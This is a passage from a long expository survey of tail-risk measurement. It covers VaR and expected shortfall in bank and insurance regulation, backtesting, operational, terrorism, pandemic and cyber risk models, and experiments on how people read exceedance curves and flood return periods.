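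IFLR's *PRIMER* on market risk lists supervisors' complaints about VaR after the crisis. The normal distribution understated extreme losses, banks had assumed they could sell any position within a fixed holding period, and the rules ignored the risk that borrowers in the trading book would default. All three are faults in the inputs or the scope of the rules, whereas the fault in VaR itself is that it ignores how far losses can exceed it.

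Basel 2.5, the Basel Committee's quick response in 2009, also dealt mainly with inputs. Banks had to add a charge for defaults and downgrades and a second VaR calculated with prices from a year of severe stress. The Bank of England's *CP9/26* (2026) calls these changes a necessary short-term fix that left the rules much more fragmented.

### From 99% VaR to 97.5% expected shortfall

The Committee adopted a fuller reform in January 2016 and revised it in January 2019. Bankers call it the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). It replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% ES, a level the Committee chose so that capital would stay about the same for well-behaved risks. For a normal distribution with standard deviation s and a mean of zero:

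VaR(99%) = 2.33s and ES(97.5%) = 2.34s

With heavier tails, ES is larger. For a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the ratio of the two is

ES(97.5%) / VaR(99%) = α/(α − 1) × 0.4^(1/α)

The factor 0.4 is 1% divided by 2.5%. European insurance rules use 99.5% VaR and Swiss rules use 99% ES, and for that pair the factor is 0.5.

| Distribution of losses | 97.5% ES divided by 99% VaR | 99% ES divided by 99.5% VaR |
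|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Pareto, tail index 4 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| Pareto, tail index 3 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| Pareto, tail index 1.5 | 1.63 | 1.89 |
| Pareto, tail index 1.1 | 4.8 | 5.9 |

Studies of daily share prices often find a tail index near 3. At that value, moving from 99% VaR to 97.5% ES raises the reported figure by only about 11%. The change matters far more for losses like those from earthquakes, whose tail index may be close to 1, and for positions with a small chance of a very large loss. For Taleb's trader, whose 99% VaR shows no loss, the 97.5% ES is $39. But $39 is a poor guide to the rare $1,000 loss, because that loss makes up only a twenty-fifth of the tail that ES averages.

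The other parts of the reform dealt with inputs. Banks must calibrate ES to a period of stress, which removes the problem of quiet years. They must also assume that some positions take longer to sell. The rules sort risk factors, such as interest rates or share prices, into five groups with horizons of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 120 days. If E₁ is the ten-day ES of the whole portfolio, and E₂ to E₅ are the ten-day ES figures when only factors with horizons of at least 20, 40, 60 and 120 days move, then

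ES = √(E₁² + E₂² + 2E₃² + 2E₄² + 6E₅²)

The coefficient of each squared term is the number of extra days at that step divided by ten. A position that depends only on 120-day factors has the same ES in all five terms, so its total is √12, or about 3.5, times its ten-day ES. In exchange, the basic multiplier fell from 3 to 1.5.

### Few banks plan to use it

To calculate capital under the new rules, banks can apply for permission to use their own ES model, or they can use a standardised approach, in which the supervisor prescribes the price shocks and correlations. As of early December 2026, very few have chosen the model. Canada and Japan have already adopted the rules. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which both work under the rules, chose the standardised approach.

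The European Union will apply the new rules from January 1, 2027, after two postponements. In June 2026 the Commission adopted three years of relief, including a multiplier that offsets increases in affected banks' capital requirements. The Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* explains that, without this relief, delays elsewhere would put European banks at a disadvantage. It adds that Parliament and the Council could still object. The Commission also plans permanent changes (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*).

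Britain will introduce the standardised approach on January 1, 2027, and ES models a year later. The Bank of England's (2026) guidance for 2027 still covers the stressed VaR introduced in 2009.

American regulators first proposed to replace VaR with ES in 2023. They later dropped that package, but the new one they issued in March 2026 keeps the change. The Federal Reserve justifies it in *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) by saying that ES "better accounts for tail risk". The rules would apply to the largest banks and to others whose trading activity exceeds $5 billion or equals at least a tenth of their assets. On December 1 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year, as Schroeder reported for Reuters in *Bowman* (2026). The vote is on the Board's agenda for December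 10, according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026).

The Bank of England calls the number of firms that had planned to use models "surprisingly small". One obstacle is that a bank may include a risk factor in its ES model only if it can show enough real prices for it. Over the past year it needs either 100 prices, or at least 24 with no fewer than four in any 90-day period. It must calculate capital separately, and usually more harshly, for factors that fail this test. The Bank of England found that these factors account for a material part of the capital required under models. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) describes a vicious circle, in which so few banks use models that data vendors have little reason to collect the missing prices.

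Both authorities have proposed or adopted looser data requirements, but risk managers expect only a small increase in the use of models (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). For most banks, then, the rule about which risks they may model has mattered more than the choice between VaR and ES.

### Two rules for insurers

Insurance supervisors faced the same choice with much less data. Solvency II, the European Union's regime since 2016, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to cover its 99.5% VaR over one year. According to the directive, this limits ruin to one case in 200. The Swiss Solvency Test, introduced in 2006, requires enough capital to cover the 99% ES over one year.

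European officials who prepared the directive accepted that ES had theoretical advantages. They preferred VaR because it was simpler and more familiar, and because insurers had too few observations of extreme losses to estimate an average over them. The Swiss supervisor argued that policyholders are affected by the size of an insurer's shortfall as well as by whether it fails. It also valued the coherence of ES.

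For normally distributed losses, the Swiss figure (99% ES) is only 3% higher than the European one (99.5% VaR). The insurer in the opening example, with 10,000 simulated years, loses $10,000 million in one year out of 1,000. Its 99.5% VaR is $100 million and its 99% ES is $1,090 million, so it would meet the European standard with less than a tenth of the capital that the Swiss standard requires.

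Swiss insurers also have to combine their models with scenarios, such as a pandemic, each with a stated probability. ES reflects such a scenario even when it is very unlikely. If an event with a 0.1% annual chance would cost an insurer $5,000 million, and the insurer's other losses are small, the event adds close to 0.001 × $5,000 million / 0.01 = $500 million to the 99% ES. It may add almost nothing to the 99.5% VaR. But the insurer or the supervisor chooses the probability, and if the true chance is 0.2%, the contribution to ES should be twice as large.

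The European argument about data is therefore serious. A 99.5% VaR needs no estimate of the losses beyond it, which helps a supervisor who wants comparable figures from hundreds of firms. The same omission is a drawback for anyone who needs to know the size of the disaster. The two regimes have coexisted without much trouble, and in 2015 the European Union recognised Swiss insurance supervision as equivalent to its own.

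### Scoring honest forecasts

Suppose two models give different VaRs for the same portfolio every day, and a supervisor wants to know which is better. The supervisor can give each forecast a penalty that depends on the loss that follows, then compare the models' average penalties after a year. This works only if an honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty. A risk measure is elicitable if some scoring rule has that property.

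The mean is elicitable, because the true mean gives the lowest expected squared error. VaR is elicitable too. If v is the forecast and L the loss, the penalty is

(1 − q) × (v − L) if L is at most v, and q × (L − v) if L is larger

At the 99% level, the forecaster pays 1 cent for each dollar by which the loss falls below the forecast and 99 cents for each dollar by which it goes over. Raising the forecast reduces the expected payment as long as the loss has more than a 1% chance of exceeding the forecast, so the expected payment is lowest when the forecast is the 99% VaR.

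In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011), the statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed that no such rule exists for ES. The loans from the previous section give a short proof. A loan with a 4% chance of losing 100 has a 95% ES of 80, and so does a certain loss of 80. Any rule that rewarded honest forecasts would make 80 the best forecast for each. Now suppose a coin toss that nobody sees decides which of the two the bank holds. The expected penalty is the average of the two earlier ones, so 80 must still be the best forecast. But the bank now loses 100 with probability 2%, 80 with probability 50%, and nothing otherwise, and its true ES is

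(2 × 100 + 3 × 80) / 5 = 88

The rule would therefore reward a false forecast, whatever its formula.

Some commentators concluded that ES could not be backtested and that Basel had made a mistake. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel weakened that argument in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle* (2016), where they proved that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair. If a forecaster reports v for VaR and a positive number e for ES, one suitable penalty is

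ln(e) + [v + max(L − v, 0) / (1 − q)] / e

The part in square brackets is the expression from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Its expected value is lowest when v is the true VaR, and that lowest value is the true ES. When v is the true VaR, the expected value of the whole expression is lowest when e is the true ES. For the single loan, reporting the true VaR of 0 and the true ES of 80 gives an expected penalty of 5.38. Reporting an ES of 40 instead raises the penalty to 5.69, and reporting 160 raises it to 5.58.

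A supervisor can therefore rank ES models if each bank also reports its VaR. Ranking is still difficult because the scores depend heavily on a few observations. At the 97.5% level, only about six days a year fall in the tail.

### Testing expected shortfall directly

Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely argued in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (2014) that elicitability matters for comparing models but not for deciding whether a single model is acceptable. The usual VaR backtest counts exceptions and tests whether an accurate model would have produced so many, which requires no scoring rule.

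They proposed three tests of ES, one of which needs only the daily losses, VaRs and ES figures. For every day on which the loss exceeds VaR, the supervisor divides the loss by that day's ES. An accurate model should give a total of about T × (1 − q) over T days, so the test statistic is

Z = 1 − (sum of L/ES on days when L exceeds VaR) / (T × (1 − q))

For 250 days at 97.5%, the divisor is 6.25. Z is zero on average if the model is right and negative if it understates risk. In simulations of accurate models, Z fell below −0.7 about 5% of the time and below −1.8 about once in 10,000 times. These thresholds changed little with the heaviness of the tail.

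Suppose a bank has six exceptions in a year, just below the expected average of 6.25. Five of the losses equal ES and one is ten times as large. Counting exceptions would reveal no problem, but Z is 1 − 15/6.25 = −1.4, a clear warning. The test is limited because its result can depend on a single day. Without the largest loss, the bank would have passed easily.

Basel did not adopt these tests. Its rules base capital requirements on ES but still backtest VaR, at 99% for the whole bank and at both 97.5% and 99% for each trading desk. A desk can lose permission to use its model if it has more than 30 exceptions in a year at 97.5% or more than 12 at 99%. These backtests check how often losses exceed VaR, but not how large those losses are.

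### Sensitivity to single observations

Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo raised a different objection in *Robustness and Sensitivity Analysis of Risk Measurement Procedures* (2010). They asked how much a risk figure changes when one more observation enters the data. The change is bounded for VaR read off ranked past losses, however large the new loss, but for ES calculated from the same data it grows in proportion to that loss. They proved that no procedure based on past losses can be both subadditive and robust in their sense.

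With 250 days of data, 97.5% ES averages the losses on the worst 6.25 days. If the largest loss on record changes from $15 million to $65 million, ES rises by 50/6.25 = $8 million. The 99% VaR doesn't change, because it is the third-largest loss. One proposed alternative averages VaR over a range that excludes the most extreme losses, which restores robustness but gives up subadditivity.

The sensitivity is a defect if the $65 million is a typing error, but if it is a real loss, the measure should respond to it, because it is the event that a supervisor most wants to know about. Sensitivity also depends on the estimation method. Cont and colleagues found that a VaR based on a normal distribution is even more sensitive to extreme observations than ES from ranked losses, because its volatility estimate is calculated from squared observations.

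### From 250 days to 200 years

The number of exceptions needed to judge a model can be worked out exactly if days are independent. With an accurate 99% VaR, the chance of k exceptions in 250 days is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. This gives 8% for no exceptions, 20% for one, 26% for two, 21% for three and 13% for four. The same formula with other daily chances shows how well Basel's three zones separate good models from bad ones.

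| True daily chance of exceeding the reported VaR | Green zone, 0 to 4 exceptions | Yellow zone, 5 to 9 | Red zone, 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19% | 81% |

The test reliably detects a badly wrong model, but a model that produces exceptions at twice the stated rate has a 44% chance of a green result. Under the 1996 rules, five exceptions add 0.40 to the multiplier of 3, nine add 0.85, and ten or more add 1, so a bank with 50 exceptions faces the same increase as a bank with ten.

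Supervisors do not always apply the penalty. Under Swiss rules a fifth exception within 12 months raises the multiplier, and UBS had four in 2021, according to *UBS incurred a VAR breach in Q4*. When the pandemic shook markets in early 2020, Credit Suisse's VaR almost quadrupled in a quarter, to $103 million, but finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Wins Breather Over Risk Spike* reported that neither Credit Suisse nor UBS had to hold the extra capital normally required. A waiver spares banks from having to find capital during a crisis, but it also disregards the backtest when its results are most informative.

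Counting exceptions is unworkable as a test of an insurer's annual VaR. Losses should exceed an accurate 99.5% annual VaR once in 200 years on average, so an insurer would need 500 years of results to expect the two or three exceptions that a bank expects in one year. The table compares an accurate model with one whose VaR is too low. Losses exceed that VaR in 2% of years, four times as often as stated.

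| Years of records | Chance of no exceedance if the model is accurate | Chance of no exceedance if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 30 | 86% | 55% |
| 100 | 61% | 13% |
| 200 | 37% | 2% |

After 30 years without an exceedance, a supervisor has hardly any reason to prefer one model to the other. The chance of seeing no exceedances under the bad model falls below 5% only after 149 years, and by then the insurer's business would be very different. An exceedance is more informative than a year without one, but a single exceedance could still be bad luck. Testing ES would take even longer because it requires several exceedances to average.

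Pooling insurers' records is of limited help because a market crash or a severe hurricane hits many insurers at once. If 200 insurers each report an accurate 99.5% VaR, the pool averages one exceedance a year, but it might have none for decades and then 40 in one year. If a single crash caused all 40, they would be closer to one independent observation than to 40.

Supervisors can instead test the parts of a model for which data arrive more often, as Clark did by comparing simulated storms with real ones. The new bank rules include a test of this type. Each day, the bank compares the profit or loss that its ES model calculates from actual price changes with the profit or loss on the desk's books. One statistic measures how closely the two series rise and fall together, and another measures how similar their distributions are. Banks complained that good models could fail the test, and the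 European Commission agreed that a failure did not necessarily mean the model was faulty. It has made the test non-binding for three years, and the Bank of England has proposed to do the same.

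## Rare losses with little data from 2001 to 2026: operational, terrorism, pandemic and cyber risk

The Basel rules for operational risk set banks a target even harder to check than an insurer's 200-year loss. Operational risk is the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events, and it includes fraud, rogue trading, fires and lawsuits. Under Basel II, agreed in 2004, a bank could use its own model to calculate the capital it needed for these losses, but it had to set that capital at the 99.9% VaR over one year, which is the 1,000-year loss. A decade later, many banks still had no more than 10 or 15 years of records.

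### Frequency and severity

*Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015) describes the usual method, the loss distribution approach. The bank groups past losses by type of event, such as external fraud, and by line of business. For each group, it models the number of losses in a year, usually with a Poisson distribution, and fits a severity distribution, which gives the probability of each size of loss. It then simulates many years, drawing the number of losses and the size of each one from these distributions. Finally, it combines the groups, assuming some correlation between them, and finds the total loss that only one simulated year in 1,000 exceeds.

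The result is an aggregate exceedance curve, as in catastrophe modelling. But a hurricane model works out losses from wind speeds and the strength of buildings, whereas here the largest losses come straight from the fitted severity curve. When losses are heavy-tailed, a very bad year usually contains one enormous loss, so for large x

P(year's total > x) ≈ n × P(one loss > x)

where n is the average number of losses a year. Suppose a bank has 20 losses a year above $100,000. For the left side to equal 0.1%, a single loss must have a 1 in 20,000 chance of exceeding x. Ten years of records contain only about 200 losses, so the bank has to extrapolate far beyond the largest of them. If the losses follow a Pareto distribution with tail index α, then

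1,000-year loss ≈ $100,000 × 20,000^(1/α)

| Tail index α | 1,000-year loss |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | $0.4 billion |
| 1.1 | $0.8 billion |
| 1.0 | $2 billion |
| 0.9 | $6 billion |
| 0.8 | $24 billion |

The Hill estimator is a standard way to estimate the tail index. It divides each loss by the threshold, takes the logarithm of each ratio, and divides 1 by the average logarithm. With 200 losses and a true index of 1, the estimate falls between about 0.86 and 1.14 in 19 cases out of 20. The capital figure could then range from $0.6 billion to $10 billion, even if the bank has chosen the right type of curve.

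In a real example from Ames and colleagues, an American bank fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal distribution, to one group of its losses. Versions of the curve that fitted the data almost equally well implied capital of $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion.

Banks also had to choose the type of curve. Dutta and Perry (2006), in *A Tale of Tails*, fitted several types to the loss records of seven American institutions, each with at least 1,000 losses. Some curves passed statistical tests of fit but gave 1,000-year losses larger than the institution's total assets. These tests mainly check the range where there are data, so a curve can pass and be badly wrong about the 1 in 20,000 loss. An extreme-value method, which fits a curve only to losses above a high threshold, gave reasonable figures for just two of the seven institutions.

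Dutta and Perry were more hopeful about a flexible four-parameter curve, the g-and-h distribution. It gave consistent results for all seven institutions, with median capital of 0.79% of assets. But they counted a capital figure as reasonable only if it was below 3% of assets, so they chose the curve partly because of the figures it produced. They add that a 10% limit would have led to the same conclusions. Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger later showed that if losses do follow this distribution, extreme-value estimates approach the true tail extremely slowly, so the two methods are a poor check on each other.

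### Expected shortfall under a power law

Switching from VaR to ES would have made these figures less stable. Let v be the VaR of a Pareto distribution. Among losses larger than v, the share that also exceed some higher level x is

(θ/x)^α / (θ/v)^α = (v/x)^α

ES is v plus the average amount by which these losses exceed v, and that average is the area under the new curve:

ES = v + ∫ (v/x)^α dx, from x = v to infinity

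If α is greater than 1, the integral equals v/(α − 1), so

ES / VaR = 1 + 1/(α − 1) = α/(α − 1)

The ratio doesn't depend on the smallest loss θ or the confidence level, so it is the same at 95% as at 99.9%. It rises from 2 to 11 as the index falls from 2 to 1.1, and ES is infinite when the index is 1 or below.

Small errors in α therefore have large effects on ES when α is near 1. If a bank estimates α to be 1.1 from 100 large losses, the standard error is 0.11. ES is about six times VaR if α is one standard error higher than the estimate, and infinite if it is one standard error lower.

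Operational losses fall in this range. Chen and Wang cite a study that found tail indices between 0.7 and 1.2 for eight business lines, using data the Basel Committee collected. Six of the eight were below 1, but only two significantly. If losses in even one line have an infinite mean, the whole bank's losses do too, and so its ES is infinite.

A simulation does not show that the expected loss is infinite, because the average of any finite number of simulated losses is finite. The average keeps growing as more trials are run, and with a tail index of 0.8, a hundred times as many trials typically raise it about threefold.

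In 2006 Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, warned about the effect of such heavy tails on the loss distribution approach, including its allowance for diversification. If a bank has eight independent business lines with identical Pareto losses, the VaR of the total far out in the tail is about 8^(1/α) times the VaR of one line, where α is the tail index. With an index of 1.2 this is 5.7 times, so the bank needs less capital than the eight lines would need separately. With an index of 0.8 it is 13.5 times, so the bank needs about two thirds more. Chen and Wang report that for independent Pareto losses with an index of 1 or less, spreading a fixed exposure over several of them raises VaR at every confidence level, not only far out in the tail, so insurers have no reason to share such risks. The result assumes that the losses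 have no ceiling.

### Why regulators withdrew the models

A bank's own records contained few large losses, so many banks added losses from a shared database. The largest such database, ORX, held some 350,000 losses from 65 firms, with the firms' names removed. A fine for rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, could raise the capital requirement of a bank that had never helped to set LIBOR, because that bank could not identify the fine in the data and argue for excluding it.

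Better controls did not lower a bank's capital requirement. Banks could use expert scenarios and assessments of their controls as extra evidence, but Ames and colleagues write that the industry expected American supervisors to accept these only when they increased capital. Supervisors feared that banks would otherwise choose optimistic scenarios and assessments. By mid-2014, operational risk made up a median of 24% of risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements depend, at eight large American banks. Ames and colleagues were not neutral, since one of them, Scott, took part as a consultant to State Street, which had the highest share of the eight, at 32%.

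Supervisors still reached a similar verdict. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed to abolish the models. The Committee argued that they were too complex and that banks' methods differed too much for anyone to compare the results, which had weakened confidence in capital ratios generally. Even Giulio Mignola, the chairman of ORX, thought the 1,000-year standard was fundamentally flawed, according to Central Banking's *Basel’s ‘99.9% standard’ for op risk is unreliable, says ORX chief*. Other practitioners objected to the withdrawal. Risk.net's *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk* reported complaints of a "tantrum-like reaction" that the evidence did not support.

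The final rule, agreed in December 2017, replaces the simulated tail with a formula:

capital = B × ln(e − 1 + (A/B)^0.8)

B is a percentage of a measure of the bank's income, and A is 15 times its average annual operational loss over ten years. If A equals B, the logarithm is 1 and capital is B. If the bank's average losses then double, its capital rises by 24%, whereas in the Pareto example a fall in the tail index from 1.0 to 0.9 tripled capital. The European Union and Britain fixed the logarithm at 1, so past losses there do not affect the requirement. South Africa required its banks to comply by July 2025, according to BLSA's *Revised operational risk framework (Basel III)* (2025).

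The formula is stable because it no longer estimates the 1,000-year loss. Ames and colleagues had suggested a compromise in which banks would calculate a 95% VaR and regulators would multiply it by a fixed factor. This would have kept the part of the model that can be tested against data, but the factor would have depended entirely on what regulators assumed about the tail. If annual losses followed a Pareto distribution, the right factor would be 50^(1/α), which is 26 for a tail index α of 1.2 and 133 for an α of 0.8.

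*Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reported that banks were adapting their existing operational risk models for Pillar 2, the part of the rules under which supervisors review a bank's own assessment of its capital needs.

### A finite mean for wars and pandemics

Deaths in wars and epidemics also produce tail indices below 1, but here the ceiling is known, because no event can kill more people than are alive. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb used this fact to estimate a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, convert each death toll y into a new number z:

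z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

H is the world's population and L is the smallest toll they count. For ordinary tolls, z is almost the same as y. With a population of 7.7 billion, a toll of 137.5 million becomes 138.7 million. The conversion raises tolls more as they approach H, so half the population becomes 5.3 billion and the whole population becomes infinity. The converted tolls have no upper limit, so the usual extreme-value methods apply. Cirillo and Taleb fit a power-law tail to them, convert the curve back into deaths and take the area under it, which is now finite. Taleb and Cirillo stress in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) that this method differs from cutting the distribution off at H, because the conversion is smooth.

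Their data on wars cover 565 conflicts since the year 1, with deaths scaled up to the population of 2015. Above a threshold of 145,000 deaths, the tail index is 0.63. The estimated mean of these larger conflicts is 36.9 million deaths, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million. The ceiling has only a moderate effect on this estimate, which rises by 9% if the population is 9 billion instead of 7.2 billion.

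These means are a form of expected shortfall, but they average over conflicts, not years. An annual exceedance curve would also require the frequency of conflicts. In unscaled figures, wars that killed at least 5 million people began 93 years apart on average, with very irregular gaps. If such wars occur at random at that rate, the probability of 60 years without one is about 52%. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that 60 years without such a war does not show that the danger has fallen.

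*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) analyses 72 epidemics since 429 BC. The 25 that each killed more than 200,000 people have a tail index of 0.62. The paper's estimated mean for this group is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. This estimate appears too low because it uses a scale parameter that describes all 72 epidemics. With the scale fitted to the largest 25, the same formula gives about 57 million. More than three quarters of that figure comes from the area under the curve beyond the toll of the Black Death, the deadliest epidemic on record, so it depends on the power law continuing where there are no data.

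*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) argued that the data do not establish a power law. Corral found that a lognormal distribution, whose mean is finite even without an upper limit on deaths, fitted the 72 tolls as well as a power law did. Random samples from the lognormal looked like the real data, even in the two charts that Cirillo and Taleb had offered as evidence of an infinite mean. Corral also pointed out that the list is badly incomplete. It contains only the Black Death between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and the year 1485, but about one epidemic every two years after 2000. Restricting the list to 1485 through 2000 gave similar fits.

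The criticism is convincing on the shape of the tail, but it does not make the recorded average a reliable estimate of the mean. With Corral's fitted values and a ceiling of 7.7 billion deaths, the lognormal has a mean of about 14 million deaths per epidemic. The power law, with the larger scale, has a mean of about 20 million. The average of all 72 recorded tolls is 4.9 million, which is too low by a factor of three or four under either curve.

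### Terrorism models

The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion. Most insurers had covered terrorism without charging separately for it. In 2002 AIR, RMS and a third firm, EQECAT, released terrorism models. For a bomb of a given size and address, the models calculate the blast at each nearby building, then the damage and the insured loss, much as a hurricane model does with wind. Engineers know a good deal about explosions, so this part of the modeling is fairly reliable.

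The frequency of attacks is much less certain, so the firms asked experts to estimate it. AIR consulted former intelligence and law enforcement officials using the Delphi method, in which each expert answers separately, sees a summary of the other answers and may then revise their own. RMS added game theory because attackers, unlike hurricanes, respond to defences. If guards and barriers make one building harder to attack, the risk to others may rise, so the frequency estimates become out of date whenever security changes.

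How a modeller combines experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose three experts put the annual chance of a $5 billion attack at 1 in 50, 1 in 250 and 1 in 1,000. The 200-year loss, which corresponds to an annual chance of 0.5%, is $5 billion if the modeller uses the mean of the three estimates (0.83%) but zero if the modeller uses the median (0.4%).

Such estimates are also very hard to check. In 2010 a National Research Council review found the US Department of Homeland Security's risk methods adequate only for natural disasters, because nobody had tested whether its other methods were valid and reliable.

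### Cyber loss curves

Cyberattacks are far more common than large terrorist attacks, so a company can base part of its loss estimate on experience. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls the Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) the most mature attempt to quantify cyber risk. An analyst estimates how often attackers will try, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much a success would cost, each as a range with probabilities. Monte Carlo simulation then turns these ranges into a loss distribution.

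For example, a company might expect four serious attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, or 0.2 successful attacks a year on average. If 90% of successful attacks cost $1 million and 10% cost $50 million, the mean loss is $1.18 million a year. The chance of at least one $50 million loss in a year is 1 − e^(−0.02), or just under 2%.

Jackson and colleagues warn that some models of this type treat their inputs as independent, or nearly so. They add that the method assumes human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable, an assumption that fits attacks by AI systems poorly.

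For an insurer, the most important dependence is between its customers' losses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 2% annual chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the mean is $200 million a year and the 200-year loss is about $320 million. Suppose instead that half of each company's risk comes from a cloud provider they all use, which has a 1% annual chance of a failure that hits all 1,000. The mean is still $200 million, but the 200-year loss is about $10 billion. Two modellers who agree on every company's risk could therefore differ by a factor of about 30 on the insurer's 200-year loss.

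Insurers' cyber models therefore use a catalogue of events that could hit many policyholders at once, such as a cloud failure or malware that spreads by itself. Few such events have happened, and even their costs are uncertain. After a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, the modelling firm CyberCube put the insured loss at between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Because the event had already happened, this range included no uncertainty about frequency.

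The tail of cyber losses also seems very heavy. Chen and Wang cite tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7. With an index of 0.65, the 1,000-year loss is about 35 times the 100-year loss, compared with less than five times for an index of 1.5. A curve that is roughly right at 100 years can therefore be very wrong at 1,000 years.

### Stress scenarios without probabilities

If the probabilities are this weak, an institution could leave them out and rely on stress tests of named events, as Taleb proposed for banks in the 1990s. Lloyd's already asks its insurers to estimate their losses from a set of specified disasters, including a large bomb in Manhattan. For terrorism, this keeps the estimate of an attack's damage, which engineers can defend, and drops the estimate of its probability, which rests on a poll of experts. Scenarios can also reveal new ways to control a risk, which Ames and colleagues report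 often happens when a bank's experts work through a possible loss together.

Touzet and colleagues reply that scenarios without estimates of likelihood cannot support decisions about trade-offs. Suppose a bank can spend $10 million a year to prevent either a $1,000 million fraud or a $5,000 million lawsuit. If the fraud has a 2% chance each year and the lawsuit 0.1%, preventing the fraud saves $20 million a year on average, while preventing the lawsuit saves $5 million, less than it costs. A bank that knew only the size of each loss would choose to prevent the lawsuit. Also, because a list of scenarios could go on indefinitely, someone has to decide which disasters are likely enough to include, and that is an unstated judgment about probability.

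Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combined fixed requirements for unacceptable events with estimates of probability. Where the estimates are very poor, a bank can also start with the cost of a safeguard and calculate how likely a loss must be to justify it. Spending $10 million a year to prevent the fraud is worthwhile if its annual chance is above 1%, and spending the same amount to prevent the lawsuit is worthwhile if its annual chance is above 0.2%. Experts who could not defend an estimate of 2% for the fraud might still agree that the chance is above 1%.

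## Experiments on how people read curves and return periods, 1987 to 2026

An exceedance curve helps board members or regulators only if they can read it. Researchers have tested how well people read such displays since the 1980s, mostly with lay people and everyday risks. Many of the experiments measure comprehension, meaning whether people can find the right number in a display. Fewer measure whether people then use that number to make good decisions.

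### Reading numbers from curves

Ibrekk and Morgan (1987), in *Graphical communication of uncertain quantities to non-technical people*, showed nine displays of an uncertain quantity to well-educated people with little or no technical training. They asked these readers for the mean, the chance that the quantity was above a given level, and the chance that it was between two levels. The displays included an error bar, a box plot, a pie chart and several kinds of density plot, in which the height or shading shows how likely each value is. Another was a cumulative curve, which gives the chance that the quantity is at or below each level and is an exceedance curve turned upside down.

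No display was best for every question. People estimated probabilities very well from the cumulative curve, but some of them badly misjudged the mean from it. Asked for the mean of a density plot, they tended to give the most likely value unless the plot marked the mean. They estimated the mean well from error bars and box plots.

For catastrophe losses, such mistakes could be serious because the most likely loss in a year is often zero. Ibrekk and Morgan recommended printing a cumulative curve directly above a density plot, with the mean marked on both.

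The European Food Safety Authority's 2019 *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* found only one other relevant experiment on how people understand probability distributions, in which Edwards and colleagues compared ten displays. People estimated probabilities most accurately from exceedance curves (complementary cumulative curves) and poorly from ordinary cumulative curves. The poor result for ordinary curves contradicts Ibrekk and Morgan. Exceedance curves may have done better partly because they show the chance of a larger value directly, while ordinary cumulative curves require the reader to subtract from 100%.

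In both experiments, people found the mean most easily from an error bar or a box plot. A modeller who publishes an exceedance curve should therefore print the average annual loss next to it.

### What people make of a "100-year flood"

Ludy and Kondolf (2012), in *Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees*, surveyed residents of a new housing development in Stockton, California. Most of the development lies below sea level, behind a levee built to withstand the 100-year flood. They wrote to 500 households and received 114 usable replies, about three quarters of them from people with a university degree. A third said they knew the term "100-year flood", but only three of the 114 (2.6%) defined it correctly. A common mistake was to think that a major flood comes every 100 years.

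Most respondents thought a flood was about as likely as a house fire. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of a flood too large for the levee is 26%, while the chance of a fire is 4%. The term "100-year flood" is one likely cause of this error, but another is that federal rules officially placed the development outside the floodplain. The low response rate is also a reason for caution.

*Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* found that homeowners' answers about flood risk depended on the form of the question. All the homeowners surveyed lived in areas at risk of flooding. Almost 15% chose zero when they picked a probability from a list of categories, but 28% said a flood would never reach their home when asked to estimate a return period. Some of the 28% may have meant "not in my lifetime", which is reasonable behind Dutch flood defences.

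Grounds, LeClerc and Joslyn (2017), in *Expressing Flood Likelihood*, ran an experiment to test how much of the confusion comes from the return period itself, which these surveys cannot show. According to the American Meteorological Society's account, *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages*, the researchers showed 243 students a picture of flood levels on an imaginary creek. Some students saw levels labelled with return periods, some saw annual percentages, and some saw only the letters A, B and C. Within each group, some learned that the last flood to reach the 10-year level was last year, and the others that it was ten years ago. Each student then marked how likely another flood was on a line without numbers.

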